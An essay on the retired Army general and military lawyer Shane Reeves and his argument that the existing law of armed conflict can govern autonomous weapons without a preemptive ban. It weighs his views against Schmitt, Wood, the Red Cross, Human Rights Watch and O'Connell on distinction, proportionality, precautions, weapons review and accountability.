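# Shane Reeves on autonomous weapons and the existing law of armed conflict

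## Who Shane Reeves is and what the dispute is about

Shane Reeves is an American military lawyer and retired Army brigadier general who has argued since 2013, usually with co-authors, that states should not ban autonomous weapons in advance. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Reeves holds that the existing law of armed conflict can govern such weapons if states interpret and apply it properly, and he doubts that a treaty written specifically for them would succeed. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, consists of the treaties and customary rules on how armed forces may fight.

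### Career and writings

Reeves graduated from West Point, the US Army's academy for officers, in 1996 and spent seven years as an officer in armor, the branch that fights with tanks. After law school he moved to the Judge Advocate General's Corps, the Army's body of lawyers. His official West Point biography, *BG Shane Reeves*, lists posts as a brigade's lawyer at Taji in Iraq, a senior prosecutor at Fort Riley in Kansas and deputy legal adviser at Joint Special Operations Command. A brigade's lawyer tells a commander which attacks the law allows, and that experience shows in his writing, where he keeps returning to whether soldiers in combat will really follow a given rule.

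Reeves taught in West Point's law department for ten years and rose to head it. He also founded West Point's Lieber Institute for Law and Land Warfare, a research center named after Francis Lieber, who drafted the Union Army's code of war in 1863. The institute is drafting a manual on how international law applies to AI in war, with the law professor Sean Watts as a co-director, according to Texas Tech University's *Fall 2025 Military Law Watts Bio* (2025). By August 2023, Reeves was the academy's 15th dean, its chief academic officer. He took office as president of the University of Wyoming on 1 July 2026, according to Wyoming Public Media's *UW’s new president inherits ‘momentum’ and challenges, his predecessor says* (2026). Army West Point Athletics' *Academy Leadership* now lists Brigadier General Nicholas Gist as dean.

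His view of autonomous weapons comes from three main texts, which do not all commit him to the same position. In June 2013, when he was a major, he published a short essay, *Are We Reaching a Tipping Point?*, in the *Harvard National Security Journal* with Jeffrey Thurnher, an Army lieutenant colonel who taught at the Naval War College. Reeves and Thurnher (2013) called the proposed ban on autonomous weapons "exceedingly premature". Autonomous weapons are one of the essay's three case studies. The others are whether soldiers must try to capture an enemy before killing him, and whether armed forces may attack civilian hackers who join the fighting. Throughout the essay, Reeves and Thurnher complain that campaigners and humanitarian bodies are pulling the law away from what war requires.

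Reeves's longest treatment of the subject is *Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Under International Law*, a 2021 article in the *Southwestern Journal of International Law* that he wrote with Ronald Alcala and Amy McCarthy, two colleagues from the law department. The article is mostly about why a treaty would be hard to make, and its discussion of existing law is brief and hedged. Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy write that there are "strong arguments" that existing law is adequate, "assuming states properly interpret and apply" it. They do not develop those arguments, but cite other scholars who do in a footnote.

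Reeves is blunter when he talks. In *Artificial Intelligence on the Modern Battlefield*, an August 2023 episode of a West Point podcast he hosted as dean, he told his guests, the roboticist Chris Korpela and the international lawyer Hitoshi Nasu, that the push for a preemptive ban (one that states adopt before a weapon is in general use) looked to him like "a losing effort", though he added that he might be wrong. Later he said he wanted the law to develop in a way that leaves "enough legal space" for armed forces to operate successfully. So he does not regard the law as finished, but he cares about who develops it, and the 2013 essay is emphatic that states should.

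Reeves wrote in a personal capacity. According to notes in the essay and the article, the views are the authors' and not necessarily the Defense Department's. His author page on Lawfare, a national security law site, has the same disclaimer. The podcast is an official academy production, and its only disclaimer is that the episode implies no federal endorsement. Reeves's views are close to the US government's, but they are not a statement of its policy. He also cautioned against relying too much on AI in an undated interview with the Modern War Institute, another West Point center.

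### The rules that already exist

The law of armed conflict rests on a balance between military necessity, the aim of defeating the enemy, and humanity, the aim of limiting suffering. Reeves and Thurnher trace this balance to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states gave up small explosive projectiles.

Reeves and Thurnher argue that neither military necessity nor humanity is a separate rule for a soldier to weigh in each attack, because the specific rules already reflect the balance states struck between them. An officer therefore cannot plead necessity to get around a rule. After the Second World War, several German officers defended the killing of civilians as militarily necessary, but the tribunal in the *Hostage Case* held that necessity does not permit killing for revenge. For the same reason, they argue, critics cannot invoke humanity to add a duty that states never accepted,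 such as a duty to offer an enemy fighter the chance to surrender. They reason the same way about autonomous weapons.

Four of the specific rules matter most here. *Distinction* requires forces to attack only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. A gunner may fire on an enemy tank but not on the civilian bus behind it. An attack on the tank can be lawful even if it kills civilians nearby, but *proportionality* forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage anticipated. For example, it would prohibit destroying a crowded apartment block to kill one sniper.

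*Precautions* is the duty to take feasible steps, before and during an attack, to verify the target and reduce civilian harm. An attack can satisfy distinction and proportionality and still violate this duty. The D.C. Bar's *Is All Fair in War?* gives the example of a weapons cache on a school playground, which an attacker could strike at night, when no children are there.

*Weapons review* comes first, before a new weapon reaches the battlefield. A state's lawyers check whether the law already forbids the weapon. They would reject a grenade designed to wound with plastic fragments that X-rays cannot detect, because it is unlawful in itself, however it is used. A rifle passes the review, though a soldier can still commit a crime with it.

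Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to carry out these reviews. The United States is not a party. It signed the protocol on 12 December 1977, according to a paper on the website of Chatham House, a British policy institute, but never ratified it. Distinction and proportionality still bind the United States as customary law, the rules states follow because they believe they are legally required to. The Pentagon also reviews new weapons as a matter of policy, and lawyers are still arguing about how it should do so. For example, the Lieber Institute's *Weapons Law* page lists a post on rethinking the reviews for drones.

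The phrase "existing law" is more complicated when an American uses it. Treaty law requires most U.S. allies to review new weapons, but the U.S. review rests on the Defense Department's own instructions, which the department can rewrite.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy see defining autonomous weapons as the first obstacle to any new rule, since the rule would have to specify what it covers. They borrow a scheme from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that sorts definitions by whether they are based on the human's role, the machine's capability or the task.

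The United States defines autonomous weapons by the level of human involvement. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's November 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, covers weapons that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", including those with a supervisor who could override them. Human Rights Watch, the advocacy group that has led the case for a ban, also classifies weapons by human involvement but distinguishes three levels. With a human "in the loop", the weapon uses force only on a person's command. With a human "on the loop", the weapon acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it. "Out of the loop" means there is no human input. The group uses the term "fully autonomous weapon" for the out-of-the-loop kind and for any weapon whose supervision is so limited that the person watching makes no real difference.

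British military doctrine in 2018 instead defined autonomy by what the machine can do. It reserved the word "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing its own actions to achieve the result its commanders want. This much stricter definition excludes a good deal of equipment that finds and hits targets unaided.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, the Geneva body that promotes the law of armed conflict, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. It focuses on these "critical functions" because they bear most on whether an attack obeys the law. Switzerland used a similar definition in 2016 but included weapons that only partly replace a human in the use of force. It conceded that its wording probably needed to be more specific.

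The Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for enemy radars and destroys them, looks autonomous under the American and Red Cross definitions, but it isn't under the British one because it can't understand intent. A weapon can also be autonomous without AI. As Korpela explained on the podcast, a machine can operate without further human input and without using machine learning.

The Harpy is awkward for Reeves's argument. In 2013 he and Thurnher quoted the Pentagon's definition and wrote in the next sentence that no fully autonomous weapon existed or had even been designed, but the Harpy is older than their essay. The 2021 article similarly describes "fully automated" weapons as not yet fielded, then names the Harpy among weapons already in national arsenals that select their own targets. Both texts rely on the word "fully" without settling what it adds. If the Harpy counts as an autonomous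 weapon, a ban would come too late to be preemptive, at least for weapons of that type. The charge that a ban is premature becomes much easier to make if only a machine that grasps its commander's intent counts.

Most of the discussion still starts from the American definition, set out in Directive 3000.09. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, calls it the most cited state definition and notes that even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition seeking a ban, used it as a starting point. The directive also requires designers to provide for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of lethal force, though it doesn't specify a level, and it includes a procedure for waivers.

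The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023 and kept the core of the definition, but its terms are still disputed. Tan (2026) argued in July for updating them in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and observed that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons had exposed how little people agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

### The main camps

Reeves belongs to the camp that holds that existing law is enough. The United States and Britain have taken this position in Geneva, where states discuss autonomous weapons under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The United States has also told those meetings that autonomy could improve compliance with the law by making strikes more precise. Trumbull (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons*, reports that most major military powers oppose new international rules. Among scholars, Anderson,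 Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reject a ban as misguided and want states to adapt the law they have. Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy refer readers to Trumbull and to Anderson's group for the full argument.

Others want new binding rules that stop short of a total ban. Such a treaty might require an override switch or "meaningful human control", a disputed phrase. It might also specify what a commander must know before using the weapon, or who is accountable for an unlawful attack. Since 2021, the Red Cross has urged states to adopt binding rules that would prohibit the least predictable autonomous weapons and those designed to attack people, and restrict the rest. France and Germany at one point preferred a political declaration that would affirm human control over lethal force but not be legally binding.

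Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots want a full ban on autonomous weapons, mainly because they argue that such weapons could not comply with the law. By late 2018 at least 26 states had called for a ban. Russia, Israel and Turkey joined the United States and Britain in opposing one. China backed a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them.

Reeves disagrees more with people who want a ban than with those who want new rules. In the 2021 article, he and his co-authors consider what a treaty might contain, starting with a statement that existing rules apply to autonomous weapons and a duty to review the weapons before deployment. They expect provisions based on existing law to win the most support. Such a treaty would change little in the law as Reeves understands it, except that it would turn the Pentagon's review policy into an obligation if the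 United States joined. Even so, they think it would be hard to get states to start negotiating.

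## How existing rules would apply to an autonomous weapon

Reeves makes only the first step of the detailed legal argument himself. In 2013, he and Thurnher distinguished weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons used unlawfully, and accused Human Rights Watch of confusing the two. In 2021, Reeves and colleagues left the "strong arguments" for existing law to other scholars.

Michael Schmitt, who chaired the international law department at the Naval War College, where Thurnher taught, gave a fuller early account of how each rule would work. When Reeves and Thurnher made their charge against Human Rights Watch, they cited *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), where Schmitt had made the same charge a few months earlier. Much of the reasoning below is Schmitt's. Reeves agrees with the first step, but that doesn't commit him to the rest.

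### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

The dispute began with *Losing Humanity*, a report that Human Rights Watch published in November 2012 with a Harvard Law School clinic. It argued that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with the law of armed conflict, largely because they could not tell soldiers from civilians. Reeves and Thurnher replied that some battlefields have no civilians. They wrote that a weapon with virtually no ability to tell civilian from military targets might still be lawful under water, in a desert or in space.

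Schmitt illustrates the point with the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War. They were inaccurate, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. Firing them at cities was unlawful, even though the cities contained military targets, because the missiles could not reliably hit those targets. A biological weapon, by contrast, is unlawful in itself, even against enemy troops.

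This is a good answer to the claim that every autonomous weapon is unlawful in itself, but it proves less than it seems to, because Reeves and Thurnher leave out Schmitt's condition that the test depends on what the weapon is for. A system built to hunt fighters in cities must be able to tell them from civilians, and an army can't defend one that can't by pointing out that it would be harmless in a desert. A system meant for empty places needs some limit on its range or running time to keep it there.

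Even in a desert without civilians, nobody may attack soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that soldiers who surrender must show it clearly, for example by laying down their arms and raising their hands, and that machines can recognize such gestures. The law protects wounded soldiers whom an attacker should have recognized as out of action, so an infantryman in a trench has a stricter duty than a pilot overhead. By this reasoning, a cruder sensor gives its user a lighter duty toward the wounded, which creates an odd incentive to use one. Wood's safeguard is that a commander may send a weapon with a cruder sensor to fewer places.

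### Weapons review

During a weapons review, lawyers test whether a weapon is unlawful in itself. Reeves and Thurnher have no doubt that an autonomous weapon would need such a review. They note that American policy in 2012 called for at least two reviews, one before formal development and another before the weapon reached the troops.

The reviewers look at the weapon's design and intended use. Under the US Air Force instruction that Schmitt quotes, they ask whether a specific rule forbids the weapon, whether it would cause needless injury, and whether its users can direct it at a particular military target. They generally leave out proportionality and precautions, which depend on the circumstances of each attack, so a weapon can pass review and still be a bad choice for most missions. Schmitt doubts that reviews will hold back autonomous weapons as a class.

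Legal review is less likely to catch problems in a weapon that relies on software. Human Rights Watch worried about robots whose parts behave differently in different combinations, and Schmitt answered that any significant modification requires a new review. That rule works well for a new warhead but less well for target-recognition software, because retraining can change which vehicles the software flags without changing how the weapon looks. Schmitt doesn't say how large a change has to be to count as significant. On the West Point podcast, Nasu described building legal limits into a weapon as fixed technical parameters, with data that "could be adjustable any time". That flexibility is useful to a commander, but the weapon in the field may soon differ from the one the lawyers approved. Korpela's remedy was constant testing and evaluation, which is sensible but is not the same as two legal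 reviews.

Some critics think no review could be good enough, because nobody can fully predict what these systems will do. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that machine-learning systems respond to countless features of their surroundings and find opportunities their designers never foresaw. Anderson and colleagues conceded in 2014 that self-learning machines might produce unpredictable effects, as might opposing sides' autonomous weapons when they encounter each other. They compared such risks with those of artillery and missiles, where the legal question is whether a particular use is lawful.

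Wood similarly replies that a weapon only has to be predictable enough for its mission, so a less predictable weapon can lawfully be used on fewer missions. This refutes the argument that unpredictability rules out every use. But it requires the commander to know how unpredictable the weapon is, and with an opaque system, perhaps nobody does.

### Distinction

Several people help apply the rule of distinction, most of them before the attack. The commander chooses the area, the time and the kind of target. Programmers and operators set the confidence level the software must reach before the weapon fires. The software then compares each object it detects with those settings, possibly with nobody watching.

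An attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat them as one. Schmitt takes this to mean enough doubt to make a reasonable attacker hesitate, and the amount needed is higher in heavy fighting than in a quiet area. He thinks software could estimate the probability that someone is a lawful target, lowering it for a child and raising it for a person firing a weapon. But he expects it to be very hard to express "reasonable" doubt as a software setting.

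A hypothetical example, not Reeves's own, shows why the commander's information matters as much as the sensor. Suppose a sensor correctly flags 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones, and the weapon attacks whatever the sensor flags. The area contains 20 military vehicles.

| Civilian vehicles in the area | Military vehicles attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked | Civilian share of all targets |
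|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 19 | about 2 | about 10% |
| 1,000 | 19 | about 20 | about 51% |

The sensor is equally good in every row, but it targets no civilians on an empty plain, and over half its targets on a busy highway are civilian. The law sets no numerical threshold that would make 10% acceptable and 51% unlawful. The commander has to judge what is reasonable, which requires an estimate of civilian traffic that no test of the sensor can provide.

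Wood notes that some existing anti-tank systems search for particular sounds or ground vibrations and may mistakenly attack construction or farm machinery. In his view, this can make a particular use of the weapon unlawful, but not the weapon itself. Even then, the use might be justified if destroying the tanks is critical and no more discriminating weapon is available.

Wood argues more broadly that distinction regulates attacks, not weapons. He imagines an enemy command center in a city, important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths, with five to ten civilians working inside. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. An armed drone that recognizes uniforms well but sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol would probably shoot three to five of the civilians. One objection is that the drone would pick out a cleaner and shoot him, whereas the bomb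 would kill him because he was near the target. Wood replies that the drone is not an agent and cannot "attack" anyone in the legal sense. Only the commander attacks, and he has directed the drone at the command center, as he would have directed the bomb.

Wood acknowledges that this claim is controversial. It is fairly persuasive for a single building, where the drone would clearly save lives, but much less so for a weapon that searches a long stretch of road for vehicles. Such a weapon aims at whatever its sensor flags rather than at a particular building, so the outcome depends almost entirely on its error rate and the traffic on the road.

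Reeves raised a doubt about distinction on the West Point podcast in 2023. Nasu had just called a machine's ability to tell military targets from civilians "a technical problem, not a legal problem". Reeves didn't disagree, but he pointed out that the line between civilians and fighters had become increasingly blurred over the previous 20 or 30 years. Soldiers have great difficulty telling a civilian who is taking part in the fighting from one who isn't, and he asked whether it was realistic to expect a machine to do it.

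Korpela said he believed so, and described a machine working beside a soldier at a checkpoint. The machine could take more risk than the soldier, and its designers could prevent it from using lethal force at all. Nasu in effect answered with the research he had already described, which aims to program into the machine the limits that rules of engagement place on soldiers. Reeves seemed receptive and suggested that a machine would have the advantage of feeling no emotion.

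Korpela's answer changes the question, though. A machine that can't use lethal force is easier to trust because it doesn't make the decision that worried Reeves. Wood answers more directly. Where fighters wear no uniform, he would program the weapon to hold its fire until someone commits a visibly hostile act. He admits that this would miss a lookout or someone phoning in mortar strikes, and accepts that a cautious program would treat such people as civilians. Civilians would be safer, but an army facing mortar fire may not want to buy a weapon that ignores the people directing it.

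### Proportionality

The commander who approves an attack decides whether it is proportionate, and his decision is judged by what he could reasonably expect beforehand. If he reasonably expected five civilian deaths and the strike caused fifteen, he broke the proportionality rule only if five would have been excessive.

Schmitt thinks that machines could handle the half of this calculation that concerns civilian casualties. Armed forces already estimate these with a formal method based on the weapon's precision and blast, the buildings nearby and the likelihood that people are inside, and a computer could do much the same. Military advantage is harder to estimate because it changes with the battle. For example, destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops is worth more than destroying the same tank far from the front.

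*Losing Humanity* argued that no program could reproduce the human judgment that this weighing requires. Schmitt largely agrees about the near future, and proposes that people make the judgment in advance. A human would set a very conservative limit on the civilian harm acceptable for destroying a tank. The software could raise the limit in specified situations, such as finding a concentration of tanks, and operators could change the limit as the war went on.

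The disagreement is mostly about timing. Schmitt's machine applies a human judgment that may be hours old by the time of the attack. Suppose a commander sets the limit at dawn and the enemy brigade collapses by noon. The tank now has much less military value, so a limit that was reasonable at dawn could permit an excessive attack. An operator can lower the limit unless the enemy has jammed the radio link. Schmitt is right that human commanders also make bad judgments under pressure, and that the law requires them to be reasonable, not perfect. But a reasonable commander would have to limit how long a weapon can fly on old instructions while out of contact.

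### Precautions

Schmitt criticizes *Losing Humanity* for ignoring precautions, which he considers central to the controversy. If another sensor would noticeably improve identification and is practical to use in the circumstances, the attacker has to use it.

In the vehicle example, suppose the commander adds a second sensor of the same quality and the weapon attacks only when both flag a vehicle. If the sensors make their mistakes independently, the weapon still attacks about 18 of the 20 military vehicles. On average it attacks fewer than one of the 1,000 civilian vehicles, down from 20. But if both sensors mistake the same tractors for tanks, the second sensor barely reduces the number of civilian vehicles attacked. The commander therefore needs to know what kinds of mistakes the sensors make as well as how many.

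When several weapons would achieve the same military result, the attacker must also choose the one likely to harm civilians least. Schmitt concludes that using an autonomous weapon would be unlawful if a human-controlled one could achieve the same result with less civilian harm and without significant risk to its operator. Wood points out that the rule can also favor an autonomous weapon. In his command center example, the drone would kill fewer civilians than the bomb, so he thinks choosing the bomb would be illegal.

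These duties are a strong part of the case for existing law, because they apply to every attack and become stricter as weapons improve. They are weakest after launch. An attacker must cancel an attack if it becomes clear that the civilian harm would be excessive, but this is possible only if somebody is watching and can still stop it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that when a drone flies behind enemy lines under jamming, its operators can't verify what it detected, sometimes even after the strike. The Pentagon partly anticipated this problem in its 2012 directive, which required weapons designed to finish an attack within the time the commander intended, or else stop or ask for human input. This limits how long a weapon can go wrong, but it doesn't help operators see civilians arrive, for example on a school bus.

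### When nobody intended the harm

*Losing Humanity* also asked whom to punish if a fully autonomous weapon killed unlawfully. Schmitt answers that there are always people to hold responsible. Someone who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is guilty of them, and so is a commander who knew or should have known about the programming and did nothing. An operator who sends a system that can't recognize civilians into an area full of them commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack.

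Castellanos-Jankiewicz responds to Schmitt's position. International criminal law requires intent, and in his view intent is hard to find when a machine makes the final selection. He cites a Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026 after its operators programmed it to attack propane tanks. He writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". He adds that the companies that build such systems escape responsibility altogether.

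In the vehicle example, a commander who launches the weapon knowing that 1,000 civilian vehicles are on the road is in serious trouble on Schmitt's account, even if he had no particular victim in mind. If he had good reason to believe that the road was empty, he made an honest mistake, as artillery officers sometimes do. The case is harder if he never asked about the traffic. Although Reeves and colleagues find "strong arguments" for existing law, they acknowledge in a footnote that it may fall short here. They cite the law professor Jens Ohlin's view that international law can deal with intentional war crimes involving autonomous weapons but may be poorly equipped for reckless ones, and they suggest that a treaty might clarify who is liable.

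Another response is to look beyond the person who launched the weapon. Mitt Regan, a law professor at Georgetown, argues in an article summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Regan on AI-Enabled Weapons and the Law of War* (2026) that the debate focuses too much on the final moments of an attack. In his view, whether a weapon complies with the law depends on a system of people, machines and institutions. Their work begins with the first deliberations about building the weapon, continues through testing, training and legal review, and includes examining what happened after its use.

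Regan's example is the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Schmitt uses the same disaster to show that human control does not always prevent such mistakes. The ship's computers correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. Regan attributes the disaster to how the crew and the ship's displays worked together, because the interface had known flaws that nobody had corrected.

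Reeves had raised a similar possibility on the West Point podcast, when he asked Korpela whether responsibility might shift from commanders to the people who develop and buy the weapons. Korpela replied that commanders should think of the machines as part of their team, which doesn't really answer the question. Regan's approach is probably the better guide to preventing such deaths, since it directs attention to the interface before anyone is killed. It is less useful to a prosecutor, because the more people contribute to a fatal mistake, the harder it is to prove that any one of them committed a crime.

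### The same argument in cyber warfare

In the 2013 essay, Reeves and Thurnher apply the same reasoning to computer hackers. They discuss the *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how existing international law applies to cyber warfare. An independent group of experts wrote the manual under Schmitt's direction for a NATO-accredited center in Estonia. Under Rule 29, civilians may take part in cyber operations that amount to hostilities, but they lose their protection from attack while they do so. Newspapers reported that armies could now kill hackers, and some critics accused the experts of inventing new law to justify it.

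Reeves and Thurnher answer that the rule is old. Under it, a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection, whether he uses a rifle or a computer. The manual also applies only in armed conflict, so NATO cannot use it to justify bombing hackers who are only a nuisance. They call the protest against the rule a "manipulative tactic" for suppressing lawful attacks.

That accusation is harsh, given that they concede on the same page that there are legitimate questions about when a cyber conflict becomes an armed conflict, who counts as a civilian in it, and what taking a direct part means. Suppose a volunteer writes malicious code in March and the army uses it in June to shut down an enemy radar. Rule 29 makes him a lawful target "for such time" as he participates, but it doesn't specify whether that means March, June or the months between.

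Reeves and Thurnher also list cyberspace among the places where an autonomous weapon might be lawful even if it cannot tell civilian from military targets. But civilians are harder to avoid on a network they share with soldiers than in a desert. Schmitt describes an autonomous system that attacks such networks, and warns that its malware could be indiscriminate if its design made it likely to spread into civilian systems.

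## Why Reeves opposes a preemptive ban

Reeves's case for existing law does not rule out a ban as an extra safeguard, so he needs a further argument against one. He and Thurnher made that argument in 2013, and much of it is about who should make the law of war.

### A balance for states to set

Reeves and Thurnher describe two ways the balance between military necessity and humanity can fail. Giving necessity too much weight leads to atrocities like those that tribunals punished after the Second World War. If humanity gets too much weight, the result is "burdensome regulations" that armies are less likely to obey, and the law stops restraining soldiers once they dismiss it as unrealistic. Reeves and Thurnher think the law is now drifting toward this second failure.

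Reeves and Thurnher have much better evidence for the first failure. For the second, they cite an earlier article by Reeves and another Army lawyer, Rob Barnsby, about states ignoring the law out of frustration with over-regulation, but they give no example of an army that did so. They also mention some evidence against it. In Afghanistan, American forces accepted limits on force that the law did not require, and the Obama administration required officials to consider capture before a drone strike outside active combat zones. Reeves and Thurnher cite these limits to show, correctly, that a policy does not become law just because an army follows it. But the limits also suggest that armies can accept strict rules, at least in wars that don't threaten their country's survival.

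The next premise is that states should set the balance, because they make the law and suffer most when it goes wrong. I doubt many civilians under bombardment would agree that states suffer most. Nor does states' role in making the law count against a ban, since a ban would be a treaty and only states can make one. Reeves and Thurnher's real objection is to outside pressure on states. They also give some states more weight than others, addressing their warning particularly to those that "regularly engage in military operations". A country that expects to face autonomous weapons but has none of its own might reasonably want a different balance.

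Their harshest premise is that advocacy groups consider only humanity, and they cite Human Rights Watch's mission statement as evidence. They say this narrow focus leaves such groups short of military expertise, and they conclude that states must not yield their authority to "unaccountable ideologues". They use that phrase at the end of the essay's three debates without saying whom they mean. It could refer only to the campaigners, or also to the Red Cross and the law professor Ryan Goodman, whom they criticize for favoring a duty to capture.

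Whether an argument is right doesn't depend on the motives of the group making it. Human Rights Watch's confusion of unlawful weapons with unlawful uses would be a mistake whoever made it. Campaigners also weren't the only ones calling for restraint. Reeves and Thurnher acknowledge in a footnote that Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, had recommended in April 2013 that states suspend research on these weapons until they agreed on a legal framework. In another footnote, they set aside Human Rights Watch's moral arguments as outside their scope, so the essay doesn't answer a large part of the case for a ban.

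### The Red Cross's narrower proposal

Reeves's disagreement with the Red Cross predates the debate over autonomous weapons. In 2009 the organization published guidance on when civilians lose their protection by joining the fighting. Many of the experts it had consulted withdrew their support because it insisted on including a section about limiting force against lawful targets. Reeves and Thurnher accuse the Red Cross of turning humanity into a separate rule. Yet they also quote the guidance's statement that necessity and humanity "neither derogate from nor override the specific provisions" of the law, so the disagreement is about how much interpretation can add to those provisions.

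The Red Cross wants the additions on autonomous weapons made by treaty, which meets the objection that only states should make law. In 2021 it proposed prohibiting the least predictable weapons and those that target people, and limiting what the others can target, where they can operate and for how long. It also suggested confining these other weapons to places without civilians and requiring human supervision.

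Much of the 2013 argument doesn't apply to the Red Cross's proposal. Reeves and Thurnher's best example is a weapon that is harmless to civilians because it operates under water or in a desert. The proposal could allow that weapon if it attacked submarines or tanks and behaved predictably. The two sides disagree about weapons that target people. The proposed rule would forbid Wood's uniform-recognizing drone, even where a bomb would kill more civilians. That should trouble anyone who cares only about the number of civilian deaths. The Red Cross's answer is partly ethical, because it doesn't think a machine process should decide which people die.

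### Is a ban still premature?

In 2013, Reeves and Thurnher called a ban premature because nobody had developed the weapons and nobody knew how well they would work. They also pointed out that states were already being careful. The Pentagon had issued its directive, and the United States and Britain had said they had no plans to develop fully autonomous weapons.

The first reason was already doubtful because of the Harpy, and it no longer holds after the Russian drone strike of July 2026. The remaining argument is narrower, that a ban on the whole class would also rule out better weapons that engineers might build later. This supports writing a ban carefully or including a review date more than it supports having no ban at all. It is weaker still against a suspension of the kind Heyns proposed, because states could lift it. Suspending research would have a drawback, though, because research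 is how anyone would find out whether the weapons can protect civilians.

On the West Point podcast in 2023, Reeves said a preemptive ban was probably a losing effort because technology always reaches the battlefield. The argument in 2013 had been that it was too early to ban the weapons. Together, the two arguments imply that a ban would never have been timely.

The stronger half of the "premature" argument is the hope that autonomous weapons will spare civilians. If they do, a ban would defeat its own purpose by depriving commanders of a way to reduce harm. Reeves and Thurnher call the technology's promise uncertain and write that nobody can predict how likely it is to be fulfilled. They draw on a paper by two law professors, Anderson and Waxman, which is a reasonable source for the argument but does not test any weapon.

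Korpela was more confident on the podcast. He predicted that in 20 years it might be a war crime to fire a traditional artillery shell, because nobody can recall or disarm it once it leaves the gun. Reeves said this was a humanitarian argument, the same kind that supporters of a ban believe they are making. He asked Nasu whether the supporters' efforts were shortsighted by comparison. Nasu replied that the new weapons were "the way to increase the humanitarian benefit", and doubted that many people would still seriously consider a ban in ten years.

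Korpela's comparison favors autonomous weapons because it measures them against an unguided shell, when armies already have guided weapons that a person aims. Guidance determines whether a weapon hits its target, but autonomy changes who or what chooses that target, so the useful test would compare a machine's choices with a trained operator's, using the same sensors and equally accurate munitions. Neither the essay nor the podcast includes such a test or any casualty figures, and Wood's command center is a thought experiment. The promised gain is plausible for some missions, but Reeves hasn't shown that it exists, so opponents of a ban shouldn't count it as an established benefit.

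### Rules that bind only the law-abiding

On the 2023 podcast, Reeves argued that hostile states could use a new rule for lawfare, the use of law as a weapon. Law-abiding countries would obey the rule, while hostile states would ignore it and use it against those who complied. Nasu agreed, and said that even a halfway measure would cause "troubles for law abiding nations only". This argument doesn't depend on how good the weapons are. In 2013, Reeves had applied the word "lawfare" to critics trying to restrict powerful armies.

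Suppose two rivals sign a treaty requiring a person to approve every attack, and one cheats. When both sides jam each other's radios, the honest side's drones must hold their fire, while the cheat's drones can keep attacking. The cheat can also allege a violation whenever one of the honest side's drones malfunctions. This is a serious worry, especially since an inspector may not be able to tell from the outside whether a drone waits for approval.

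The same reasoning counts against almost every rule of war. A force that hides among civilians gains an advantage over one that tries not to kill them, yet Reeves doesn't conclude that armies should abandon distinction. He would have to show that a ban's disadvantages for countries that obey it outweigh its benefits. His argument also depends on rivals being willing to cheat, and on the podcast neither he nor Nasu offered evidence about any country's compliance.

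Reeves himself asked why campaigns against the technology matter if it is inevitable. Nasu answered that democracies need public support and willing engineers, citing Microsoft workers who protested against the company's work on augmented-reality goggles for the military. A campaign could therefore slow American development without slowing anyone else's. That makes the position consistent, but it also means the technology is less inevitable than Reeves suggested, at least in countries where people can object to it.

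### The case from conscience

In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, a 2023 essay, Notre Dame law professor O'Connell rejects the idea that states may set the balance wherever they like, though she does not name Reeves. She argues that the prohibition on force and the basic principles of humanitarian law are natural law, which no treaty or reinterpretation can weaken. She thinks they already forbid fully autonomous weapons, so a ban would mainly teach people what the law is. She and Reeves therefore both think existing law is sufficient, but they disagree about what it requires.

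Her first argument is that a learning machine is unpredictable. A programmer might tell it to attack members of the Islamic State, and it might "learn" to attack Iranian protesters, whom their government also labels terrorists. This is a strong objection to a weapon that can rewrite its own limits after launch, but it doesn't apply if engineers freeze the weapon's software before launch. The Russian drone in Ukraine attacked the kind of object its operators had chosen, and that choice made it dangerous.

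O'Connell also points out that the argument about civilian casualties applies only once a war is under way, but an autonomous weapon might start one. If a patrol drone wrongly fires on a neighboring country's ship in peacetime, the fact that it hit only sailors is no defense. Reeves and Thurnher don't deal with this problem, because the law of armed conflict covers how states fight, while other rules cover the decision to go to war.

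O'Connell's deepest objection would remain even if engineers made the machines predictable. She calls the missing human conscience "an insurmountable barrier" and compares killing by machine to the automated slaughter of cattle. She argues that respect for the victim's dignity requires a person to be present when the decision to kill is made. That decision must be much more specific than a commander's choice to launch a drone. She endorses a standard from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, under which a person must understand the particular attack, be able to notice changes and call it off, and have time to think. She accepts that this would amount to a ban.

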